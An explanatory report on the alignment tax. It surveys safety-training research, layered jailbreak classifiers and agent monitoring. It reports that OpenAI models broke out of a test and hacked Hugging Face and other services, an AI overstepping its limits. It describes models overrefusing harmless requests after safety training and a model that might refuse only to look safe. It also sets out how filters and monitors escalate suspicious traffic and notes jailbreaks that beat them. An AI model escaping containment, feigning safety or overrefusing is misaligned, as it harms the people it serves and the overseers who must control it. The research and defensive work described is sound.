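# Lowering the Alignment Tax So That Less Careful AI Developers Adopt Safety Measures

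## What the alignment tax is and why the least careful developer matters

The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the performance, money or time a developer gives up by building a safe AI system instead of an otherwise similar unsafe one. Alignment is a narrower idea than safety. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023), a paper on how public institutions can support alignment work, defines an aligned system as one that acts as its developer intended. Such a system can still help a malicious user build a weapon. In practice, the tax includes what developers give up to prevent both misalignment and misuse. A "safety measure" here means anything a developer does to lower the chance that its system causes serious harm in either way, including training methods, filters, tests, security and delay.

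Developers differ in how much of the alignment tax they will accept. One strategy for reducing the risk from AI is therefore to lower the tax until safety measures are so cheap, effective and easy to obtain that even the least careful developers adopt them voluntarily. The strategy is aimed at laggards, meaning developers whose safety practices are well behind those of the most careful developers, however capable their models are.

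### Origins of the idea

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early version of the argument in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017). He compared two projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Both had the same ideas and computing power, but one was careful enough to have a better than 25% chance of producing an aligned system, while the other cut every corner. He claimed that the careful project would take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. The careful team would write more code, test for longer, approve changes more slowly and have to pass up some fast solutions. He had no measurements and argued by analogy with other kinds of engineering, such as rockets and secure operating systems, where strong demands on safety or reliability commonly add that much time or more.

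In a talk that the conference series Effective Altruism Global published in April 2020, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished two responses to the alignment tax: paying it and reducing it. According to a summary on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, paying the tax can mean persuading individual developers to pay, or helping groups of them coordinate so that they all do. Researchers can reduce the tax by advancing kinds of algorithm that are easy to align, so that developers come to prefer them, or by finding aligned versions, with a low tax, of the algorithms developers already use.

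A less careful developer will pay the alignment tax only if it cares about the harm, joins an agreement, or obeys a law. Reducing the tax makes safety measures less burdensome without changing the developer's motives, which is why this approach appeals to people who have given up on persuading everyone.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested for the tax in language models at the AI company Anthropic. Their safety measure was a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. They put it in front of test questions for models of different sizes, up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). On two tests of Python programming, the smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better.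 On Lambada, a language test, the prompt slightly reduced performance at every model size. Askell and colleagues concluded that the tax is small for large models. They added that it might well be larger for more intensive measures, which matters because a prompt is about the easiest safety measure to apply.

### From no tax to a prohibitive one

The reference entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place, describes two extremes. With "No Tax", aligning a system doesn't reduce its performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. With "Max Tax", aligning a system eliminates all of its performance, so the choice is between deploying an unaligned system and getting no benefit from AI. The entry describes reality as likely to be somewhere in between.

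A proposal can be perfectly safe and still have a very high alignment tax. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of a rule against building AI systems beyond the level of 2010. Systems at that level could not cause a catastrophe, but the benefits of going further are so large that many developers would ignore the rule. The paper lists low willingness or ability to pay the tax as one of seven general ways safety techniques fail.

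Many developers hope to combine several imperfect protections, but general failures, which affect many protections at once, undermine this approach. If ten protections each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together only once in ten billion cases. If the failures coincide perfectly, the chance that all ten fail is still one in ten, so nine of the protections add nothing. Unwillingness to spend money or time on safety makes failures coincide in this way, because a developer with that attitude will tend to skip filters, tests and delays alike, however good each one is.

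### Three kinds of tax

Jan Leike, who now leads alignment work at Anthropic, divided the tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a blog post he wrote while working on alignment at OpenAI.

A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. Researchers usually measure it as a drop in benchmark scores, but Leike proposed a measure closer to financial cost. His measure is the extra computing power the aligned model needs in use to match the unaligned model's score. If a model must always write two answers and keep the better one, its tax is 100%. Leike put the tax at 40% for a model that must write four answers on one task in ten, but the correct figure is 30%, because ten tasks then take thirteen answers instead of ten.

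A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning a model, including researchers' time, computing power and payment for the people who rate its answers. Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. He thought most of this expense does not depend on the model's size. If he is right, it burdens developers with small budgets most.

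A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to make a model aligned enough to release after its basic training ends. OpenAI needed about nine months to do this for GPT-3. By the time of Leike's post, it could produce "a pretty good model" within three months because it could reuse data and code. Leike did not expect this saving to last indefinitely, since more capable models will at some point need new techniques.

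The alignment tax also includes how hard a measure is to implement. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a paper on adding synthetic texts to a model's training data to improve its later behaviour, developers are more likely to use a technique that is simple to implement and reduces general ability only slightly. The researchers therefore chose a method that fits into existing training and needs no new algorithm.

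How much tax a developer can bear depends on what it uses the system for. When several companies sell similar models, Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers can easily switch. He pointed to OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less use. He conceded that the products also differed in other ways, so the case is weak evidence. The limit is much looser inside a laboratory. If AI systems do the alignment research for the next model, and that work would cost 1% of the model's budget without any tax, a 1,000% tax raises the cost to only 11%. Leike's strict limit therefore applies to commercial products, which are also where a less careful developer competes for customers.

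### Measures that pay for themselves

Some safety measures have a negative tax because they help with alignment and also improve a company's results within months. People in the field call these investments alignment windfalls. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. It can make a model less harmful and also makes it much easier to use. Leike reported that people on average preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Dung and Mai describe the method as a default ingredient in many language models.

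Windfalls matter to the strategy because developers differ in how much they care about harm to others. Suppose a measure costs a developer T and benefits it by b, and the developer would pay w to spare other people harm. A developer that follows its own preferences adopts the measure when b + w is greater than T. Careful developers have a large w and will accept a real tax. An indifferent developer, one that gives little or no weight to harm to others, has a w close to zero, so the measure has to benefit it more than it costs. A merely free measure is not quite enough, because it gives the developer no reason to take the trouble of adopting it.

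The size of b depends on who can impose consequences on the developer. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests that designing AI systems to follow the law might reduce the legal liability of those who build and use them, which would turn the tax into an "alignment subsidy". The paper leaves open whether designing systems this way reduces performance. The subsidy would be smallest for a developer that courts cannot easily reach.

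Customers are another source of b. Rinehart (2026) argued in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that competition has rewarded better alignment tools. His main evidence comes from Petri, an automated auditor that tries to elicit deception or sabotage from a model in long, realistic conversations, which a separate model then scores. Scores for misaligned behaviour fell substantially over 2025 at Anthropic, and Google and OpenAI also made significant progress. But Rinehart called xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, "a different story altogether", which counts against his argument because xAI faced the same competition. The falling scores also don't show by themselves that competition caused the fall.

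The blog post *Don't rely on a race to the top* is more cautious about the same pressure. Customers get upset when a model is unreliable, and companies hurry to fix it, but this only pushes them to fix what customers notice. Leike's figures for InstructGPT have a similar gap. He acknowledged that they leave out the tax from content restrictions, which can make a model refuse legitimate requests. Users benefit when a model understands their questions, but they gain almost nothing personally when it refuses to help a stranger with a pathogen.

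### The weight of the weakest developer

The tax matters more because a few careful developers may not be able to protect everyone by accepting it themselves. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five developers each build a powerful system. Four each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the fifth has a 20% chance, and the chances are independent. The probability that no developer causes a disaster is 0.99⁴ × 0.80, or about 76.8%, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 23.2%.

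If a new safety measure halves the risk from each of the four careful developers, the total risk falls to 21.6%. If it halves only the fifth developer's risk, the total falls to 13.5%, a reduction about six times as large. Even if the four careful developers became perfectly safe, the total would be 20%.

The result depends on how much riskier the fifth developer is. If the other four each carried a 1% risk and the fifth carried 2%, halving the risk of the four would do more good than halving the fifth's. Halving the fifth's risk does more good only when that risk exceeds roughly 4%, which is about the combined risk of the others. So the case for concentrating on laggards depends on there being a laggard that is both careless and capable of causing a disaster. A careful developer with the strongest models may be more dangerous than a careless one with weak models. Nobody has reliable figures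 for these risks.

Treating the developers' failures as independent is also a simplification, but without it, further risk reduction by the careful four can matter even less. If they fail only in circumstances where the fifth also fails, for instance because all five rely on the same flawed training method, the total risk is 20%, and halving the risk of the careful four leaves it at 20%.

A less careful developer can also raise the risk from other developers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, describes a collective action problem in which a developer that slows down to restrict dangerous capabilities, or to protect its model from theft, puts itself at a direct competitive disadvantage while the safety benefits go to society at large. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance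 of AI (GovAI), explains that some companies' safety frameworks (the published policies that link dangerous capabilities to precautions) let them lower their precautions if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. The reasoning is that a second such model adds little risk once the first is available. One careless release can therefore lead other companies to loosen precautions they would otherwise have kept.

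Anthropic, which accepts a good deal of alignment tax, shows the same concern in its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and called this approach "exportable", meaning that other companies could adopt it. The third version of this voluntary policy (Anthropic, 2026), released in February, separated what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company has an interest in this argument, since it also justifies continuing its own development. But if the argument is even partly right, getting the developer with the weakest protections to adopt a safety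 measure with a lower alignment tax would make it easier for the others to be cautious.

### The chain of conditions

The strategy works only if a researcher's idea for a safety measure leads to a lasting change in how a less careful developer's system behaves. At least seven things must go right for that to happen.

For a laggard to adopt a safety measure, an effective one must first exist, because lowering the tax doesn't help if the measure doesn't work. The International AI Safety Report of 2025, quoted by Dung and Mai, found that no current method could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs. The tax must also be low in all three of Leike's senses, because a method that doesn't reduce performance can still delay a release by months. Laggards must know about the measure, so whoever developed it has to publish it and someone at the other company has to read it. The laggard's existing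 staff must also be able to use it.

The laggard must also want the safety measure. An indifferent developer may want a system that follows instructions but have no interest in one that refuses dangerous requests. A hostile developer, one that intends harm or accepts harm to others as a means, may welcome tools that make a system more obedient and reject other safety measures. The measure must also stay in place after release. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, so a user can train the protection away. Finally, competition must not cancel the effect. A laggard that feels safer may respond by building faster or releasing more, which economists call risk compensation.

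Each condition can fail while the others hold. Suppose each holds independently with a probability of 80%. The chance that all seven hold is then about 21%. That figure is too low as an estimate, because the real conditions are matters of degree and a measure that reaches only some laggards still does some good. But it shows how a plan can look sound at every step and still be more likely to fail than to succeed. The conditions also need different remedies. Halving the price of a filter doesn't help a company that has no engineer to install it, and sending an engineer doesn't help a company that doesn't want the filter.

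## Training methods that make models safer at little cost

For less careful developers to adopt a safety measure, it must first work and have few drawbacks for them. For language models, the usual candidate is safety training, an extra round that teaches a model with general skills to refuse harmful requests. This training is quick, but it can make the model worse at mathematics, coding or following instructions.

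### Measuring the loss

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, express the performance tax as a formula:

Δ_tax = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe)

The alignment tax is the drop in a model's score on a set of general tests after safety training. A model that falls from 60% to 52% has a tax of 8 percentage points.

A developer that skips safety training incurs no alignment tax, so researchers report the tax alongside the change in harmful answers. To measure that change, they typically give the model a few hundred to a thousand harmful requests before and after training and have another model judge its answers.

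The formula misses any skill the tests leave out, as well as refusals of harmless questions unless somebody tests for them. Small differences between scores may also mean little. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, cites a survey that found only 16% of 445 articles on benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### The Safety Tax experiment

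*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much capability reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, lose through safety training. Huang and colleagues wanted to check an earlier result from the SafeChain paper, which had reported that training on its set of safety examples made a reasoning model safer and could even improve its reasoning on some tests.

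The researchers downloaded three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters each: s1.1-32B, LIMO32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. All three are based on the same general model, Qwen-32B-instruct, but had different reasoning training. They then trained each model separately on two safety datasets, going through 1,000 examples five times in each case. DirectRefusal, which they built, pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed thought and a flat refusal. The SafeChain examples contain long chains of reasoning written by a version of DeepSeek-R1.

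To test reasoning, they used competition mathematics (AIME 2024), science questions at PhD level (GPQA) and a further set of 500 mathematics problems (MATH500). To test safety, they put 1,000 harmful questions to each model. These are the results for s1.1-32B, in per cent:

| Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
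| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

Reasoning training made the model much more capable but also much more likely to give harmful answers. DirectRefusal almost eliminated those answers but lowered the model's reasoning score by 31 points, leaving it worse at reasoning than it was before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the score by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the questions.

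On the other two models, the researchers measured reasoning only with GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points and cut harmful answers from 50.7% to 6.3% in the DeepSeek model and from 29.5% to 1.2% in LIMO32B. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score by only 1 point, but harmful answers fell only to 42.1%. It lowered LIMO32B's score by 8 points, and harmful answers rose slightly, to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues concluded that both datasets make reasoning models safer, but their SafeChain result for LIMO32B contradicts this.

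Training on eight high-end graphics processors took 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and about 15 with SafeChain. A developer would therefore hardly notice the development tax, but the loss of reasoning ability would put them off.

These figures come from a crude method that mixed no reasoning problems into the safety training. DeepSeek, by contrast, says it refined its model's reasoning during the same stage that made it safer. The experiment also gives little evidence about small losses, since AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and the fall from 40% to 30% is a difference of three. But a developer that spends an afternoon on safety is likely to choose a crude method, so the experiment is a fair guide to the tax such a developer would face.

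Huang and colleagues called the trade-off seemingly unavoidable. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) took a similar view of work up to June 2025 in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They noted that earlier attempts to reduce the tax, such as merging a model's parameters from before and after safety training, had helped but still left a slight loss. Three later methods try to reduce that loss further.

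### Steering updates away from general ability

Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps. Each step uses a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how the model's error would change if each parameter moved a little. Moving the parameters against the gradient reduces the error fastest. Safety training uses only the gradient of the safety error, so it can disturb parameters that the model's other skills depend on. Sun, Zhang and colleagues treat this as a form of forgetting, in which learning a new task overwrites an old one. They think it explains part of the alignment tax, alongside other causes such as poor data.

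Their method, orthogonal gradient projection, removes the harmful part of each step:

1. Take a small sample of ordinary data for each general skill worth protecting, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, and calculate the gradient of the model's error on it.
2. Convert these gradients into directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, and drop any that nearly duplicates another.
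3. Calculate the safety gradient, g.
4. For each protected direction u, subtract the part of g that lies along it. With one direction, the new gradient is g − (g·u)u.
5. Move the parameters against this new gradient.
6. Recalculate the protected directions every few steps, because they shift as the model changes.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the safety gradient g is (3, 4), and the protected direction u is (1, 0). Then g·u is 3, and subtracting that component gives a new gradient of (0, 4). The step doesn't change the first parameter, but it makes less progress on safety. It reduces the safety error by an amount roughly proportional to the squared length of the gradient, which has dropped from 25 to 16.

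For a very small step, the change in a general skill's error is approximately the dot product of the error's gradient and the step. When the two are at right angles, the product is zero and the skill is preserved. Because this is an approximation, small inaccuracies can build up over a long training run. The method also protects only the skills that the sample data represent. When the researchers protected only helpfulness, the model lost much of its ability to answer short factual questions. Protecting truthfulness as well restored that ability.

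They tested the method on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, with 10,000 safety examples. In the fullest version of the training, the models learned first from written answers and then from comparisons between better and worse ones. Ordinary training raised Qwen's score for refusing harmful requests on the StrongReject test from 44.8 to 95.5, but lowered its instruction-following score from 64.3 to 51.9. With projection, Qwen scored 97.1 on StrongReject and 64.0 on instruction following, almost the same as before training. For Llama, ordinary training cut the instruction-following score from 67.3 to 43.3, and projection brought it back only to 57.7. Llama's StrongReject score was also lower with projection, at 94.5 instead of 99.9.

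The reported average gain overstates the benefit of projection. Sun, Zhang and colleagues report that projection increased the "average gain" from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama. That figure is the average of the percentage changes on ten tests, so a tiny change on a very hard test can change the average a lot. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Qwen answered 0.5% correctly after ordinary training and 3.0% with projection. This test accounts for about 7.5 of the 8.8 points by which Qwen's average rose, and for more than the whole rise on Llama. The researchers advise readers to look at the individual scores, where the recovery in following instructions is the strongest evidence for the method.

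Projection takes longer than ordinary safety training: 2 hours 56 minutes versus 1 hour 49 minutes in one comparison. The usual alternative, mixing 10,000 general examples into the training data, took more than four hours. The largest model in these tests had 8 billion parameters.

### Rewriting the safety data

The loss may also come from the style of the safety data. Most safety datasets contain reasoning from a different model, so a model trained on them also picks up an unfamiliar way of thinking. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) had the model being trained rewrite the data before learning from it.

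In one method, the model rewrote the reasoning in each safety example in its own words, then did the same with the final answer. A filter rejected rewrites that were longer than 5,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) or in which the model commented on the task instead of doing it. The original text replaced each rejected rewrite, and training then proceeded as usual.

Before safety training, s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model in the Safety Tax experiment, averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests. Ordinary training on DirectRefusal cut this average to 18.5%, while training on the rewritten data cut it only to 48.7%, which reduced the tax from 39 points to 9. The rewritten data also raised the average score on three safety tests from 38.3% to 96.3%, slightly below the 99.5% from ordinary training.

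The benefit varied with the data, from 21 points on the R1-ACT dataset to only about 3 on STAR-1. In a single check on the larger s1.1-32B, the reasoning score fell from 68.4% to 60.1% instead of to 47.0%. However, that model also became more vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), giving safe responses to 82.0% of a test set, compared with 91.6% after ordinary training.

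Xie and colleagues tested their explanation by rewriting different shares of 600 safety examples. As the share rose from none to all, the model's reasoning accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%, and its answers stayed closer to those it gave before safety training. This fits the idea that unfamiliar style lowers reasoning accuracy, though rewriting also changes the examples' length and content.

One of their results would suit a developer with very little money. They trained s1.1-7B on a single graphics processor using QLoRA, a cheap method that adjusts a small set of added parameters. The model reached 98.7% on the safety tests, and its reasoning score rose slightly to 59.2%. If that holds up, the alignment tax is zero. However, QLoRA training on the original data left all three safety scores unchanged to the decimal. Either that training had almost no effect or the table contains a mistake,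 so the comparison needs repeating.

Xie and colleagues also found that safety training can make models refuse harmless questions. Training on ten examples from DirectRefusal raised the safety average from 38.3% to 89.3%. But s1.1-7B went from answering every harmless question in a test of excessive caution to answering only about half, whether it trained on 10 DirectRefusal examples or 1,000. For a company that sells access to a model, these refusals could be a heavier alignment tax than a few lost points in mathematics.

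### Rewarding safe reasoning

Even with rewritten data, the model learns by copying finished examples. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

They first trained the model briefly on 100 examples, so that it would begin by considering whether a request was harmful. Next they chose practice questions of moderate difficulty for that particular model, since training on randomly chosen questions never settled down. During the main training, each response to a harmful request earned four scores:

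- whether the reasoning examined the safety of the request
- whether both the reasoning and the answer were free of harmful content
- whether the reasoning and the answer agreed with each other
- whether the answer offered useful, safe advice as well as a refusal

A program can check the rewards for the mathematics and coding problems in the same training by checking the answer or running the code. But the four safety scores, which the researchers describe as verifiable, come from OpenAI's GPT-4o, working from written guidance for each question. Human checkers agreed with it in 90% to 94% of cases. A much smaller open model did nearly as well as the grader, which matters for developers that can't or won't pay for a commercial one.

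SAVeR² also uses projection, but it changes the safety gradient only when that gradient conflicts with the reasoning gradient. In the earlier example with two parameters, the safety gradient was (3, 4). If the reasoning gradient is (1, 0), the two point broadly the same way, and SAVeR² leaves the safety gradient unchanged. If the reasoning gradient is (−1, 0), they conflict, and the result is (0, 4). Orthogonal projection would produce (0, 4) in both cases, so in the first it would remove a component that would have helped both safety and reasoning.

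Sun, Liu and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, their safety updates never harm reasoning. Any remaining loss has a limit that depends on the squares of the step sizes, so small steps keep it low. They say this "effectively" eliminates the tax, but the proof covers only the reasoning problems used in training. To preserve as much of the safety gradient as possible, the method also favours the reasoning problems that conflict with it least, which could leave the skills most at risk with the least protection.

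Even so, the measured losses are small. For a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, the average score on eight safety measures rose from 44.0% to 92.8%, while the average on five general tests fell from 65.5% to 64.8%. Models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters improved slightly on the general tests. Some losses don't show up in these averages. For example, the 7-billion-parameter model solved ten fewer of 166 competitive coding problems than before.

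The method also made the model overcautious. Safety training raised the share of harmless requests that the 7-billion-parameter model refused from 4.7% to 47.7%, and the safety scores in the paper's main comparison match those of this very cautious version. Adding harmless requests to the training data lowered the refusal rate to 22.3%, but the average safety score on two tests also fell, from 99.0% to 96.1%.

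This work includes the only test in these studies on a very large model, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. After the training, its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. On a safety test that also examines reasoning, its share of safe answers rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and the share of cases in which its reasoning correctly identified the danger rose from 38.0% to 73.0%. The training used 1,024 processors, compared with eight for the smaller models. The performance tax was low at that scale, but a small company could not easily afford the development tax.

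### From refusals to aims

Nearly all of this evidence concerns whether a model refuses harmful requests, which bears on misuse rather than misalignment. A model that pursued its own aims could refuse every request for help with a weapon because refusing wouldn't interfere with those aims, or even to look safe to its developer. A perfect score on a refusal test is therefore very weak evidence that a highly capable model shares its developer's aims.

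The speed of refusal training is another reason for caution. It can work with only ten examples, which Xie and colleagues take as a sign that training activates knowledge the model already has. They call the result "surface-level" safety. Ulurmak and Kurban leave open whether safety training changes a model's outputs without fully changing the processes that produce them.

*Alignment Pretraining* addresses models' aims more directly, by changing the data used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. It describes models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on about 550 billion tokens. For the models under test, about 1% of those tokens came from synthetic news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and stories in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice, often considers a misaligned action, and takes the aligned one.

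The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, an AI must decide whether its successor will follow the developer's specification or secretly serve the AI's own goals. On the questions that had inspired the extra documents, a model trained without those documents chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, compared with 9% for a model trained with them. On 1,503 questions for which the researchers had written no documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

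Removing text about AI from the training data worked less well, and the model chose the misaligned option 31% and 22% of the time on the two sets of questions. Removing dangerous technical knowledge is a separate measure, which matters most for open-weight models. The benefit of the extra documents also survived later training in helpfulness and safety. When the models were then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the extra documents.

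General ability declined a little. When the documents were included throughout pretraining, the average score on seven tests fell from 49% to 45%. Some scores fell further, including a drop from 66% to 55% on a test of everyday physical reasoning. Another version used less training by adding the documents only at the end, in an extra billion tokens, half of them synthetic. Its average score was 47%, and its misalignment rate after the later training was 15.2%, close to the 13.2% from using the documents throughout. A developer could therefore apply the method to a model it already has. Each full training run took about 20,000 hours of processor time, so the researchers didn't repeat them to measure how much of the difference was due to chance.

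Choosing the aligned answer to a question is also much easier than acting on it. The questions are short, with two possible answers, and models this small can't carry out the long, complicated tasks in which an AI system's aims would have real consequences. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both the questions with matching documents and those without, and both sets dealt with the same kinds of dilemma. The researchers acknowledge that they measured what a model is inclined to choose, not what it can carry out. They also found that the method did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of unsafe examples starts to behave badly in general.

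## Safety costs that do not fall to zero

Better training methods can reduce how much capability a model loses when its developer makes it safer. But they do little to reduce the costs of filters, monitoring, tests, security and delays. Whether releasing safety work for free removes one of these costs depends on what causes it.

A developer pays once for the research behind a safety measure, and anyone can then copy the method if it is published. Computing costs recur with every query, because a filter has to check each question and answer. Developers also pay staff to investigate alerts, vet customers and repair software. A test or a security upgrade can delay a model's release, and developers lose revenue when they refuse customers or withhold a product.

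Releasing a safety method for free removes most of the research cost for other developers, and lowers their computing cost if the method is more efficient than the old one. But they still need computing power, staff and time to use it, and they still lose income from customers they turn away. In a hypothetical example, a filter costs $10 million to develop and $2 million a year to run. A laggard that gets the design for free saves the $10 million but still pays $2 million a year, which adds up to $10 million over five years.

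### A filter that became much cheaper

The clearest case of a falling cost is Anthropic's filter for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described the first version. It consists of two language models, called classifiers, which they trained in three steps:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining school chemistry is permitted, for example, but explaining how to purify restricted chemicals is not.
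2. A model without training in refusal wrote questions and answers on the topics in the list. The researchers then translated and reworded these examples and recast some as jailbreaks.
3. They trained one classifier to judge questions and the other to judge answers.

The input classifier can block a question before the model answers it. The output classifier scores the answer after every token and stops the answer if the score gets too high. Sharma and colleagues left out some details for security, so even the research cost does not fall to zero for a developer that copies the system.

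According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the same work, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the prototype for prizes of up to $15,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, which here meant one technique that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype was impractical because it refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing power.

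A revised version was more practical. Of 10,000 computer-written jailbreaks tried on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers added 23.7% to the model's computing cost and raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant. In a public contest in February 2025, 339 people tried to break the system in more than 300,000 chats, and one found a universal jailbreak.

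The first version judged questions and answers separately, so attackers could hide the meaning of one in the other. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore had a single classifier judge the whole exchange in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. This worked better but cost 50% more to run. To save money, they put a cheaper classifier in front, which checked all traffic and sent about 10% to the more expensive one. Because the cheaper classifier never refused anything itself, it could raise many false alarms without annoying customers.

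They then replaced the less compute-intensive classifier with a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the numbers the guarded model already produces internally as it writes. The probe therefore adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. In the final system, the probe passed on only 5.5% of traffic.

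The table compares the four versions. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| Version | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
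| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The 3.5 in the last row is a percentage of the computing the old filter used. If the old filter added 23.7% to the model's computing, the new one should add about 0.8%. This is consistent with the roughly 1% that Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports for Claude Opus 4.0. But Opus is large and expensive to run, so the same second-stage classifier would add a larger percentage to the computing of a small, cheap model.

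The other gains are less certain. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two figures come from different tests. Within the 2026 comparison, refusals fell by about a third, and both intermediate versions refused less than the final one. The evidence for better protection is also weak. At the first version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average. If the attempts were independent, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Experts outside the prize programme also found universal jailbreaks for the version with the low-compute classifier, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

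Even so, the extra computation fell from about 24% to about 1% within a year, with no sign that protection got worse. A less careful developer could copy the design but would have to train its own probe, because a probe works only with the internal numbers of the model it was built for. It would also need people to attack the safeguard and fix the weaknesses they found.

### Monitoring agents

Anthropic's filter covers a narrow subject that few customers ask about. Unauthorized actions by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, are harder to detect. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

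OpenAI then extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. The design resembles Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that lightweight classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These review the agent's actions, available reasoning and full course of work.

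OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. That figure and Anthropic's 1% measure different things, but part of the gap probably comes from the difference in tasks. A filter can often reach a judgment from a single question and answer, while an investigator may have to follow an agent through hours of work.

Monitoring also needs staff. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts OpenAI's safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A company that trains models day and night therefore needs people who can make that judgement at any hour, even if the software is free.

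### Two pauses and a withheld model

Safety measures also delayed OpenAI's research in 2026. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then checked each run before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

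Another reason for the delay was early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its models because of its hacking ability.

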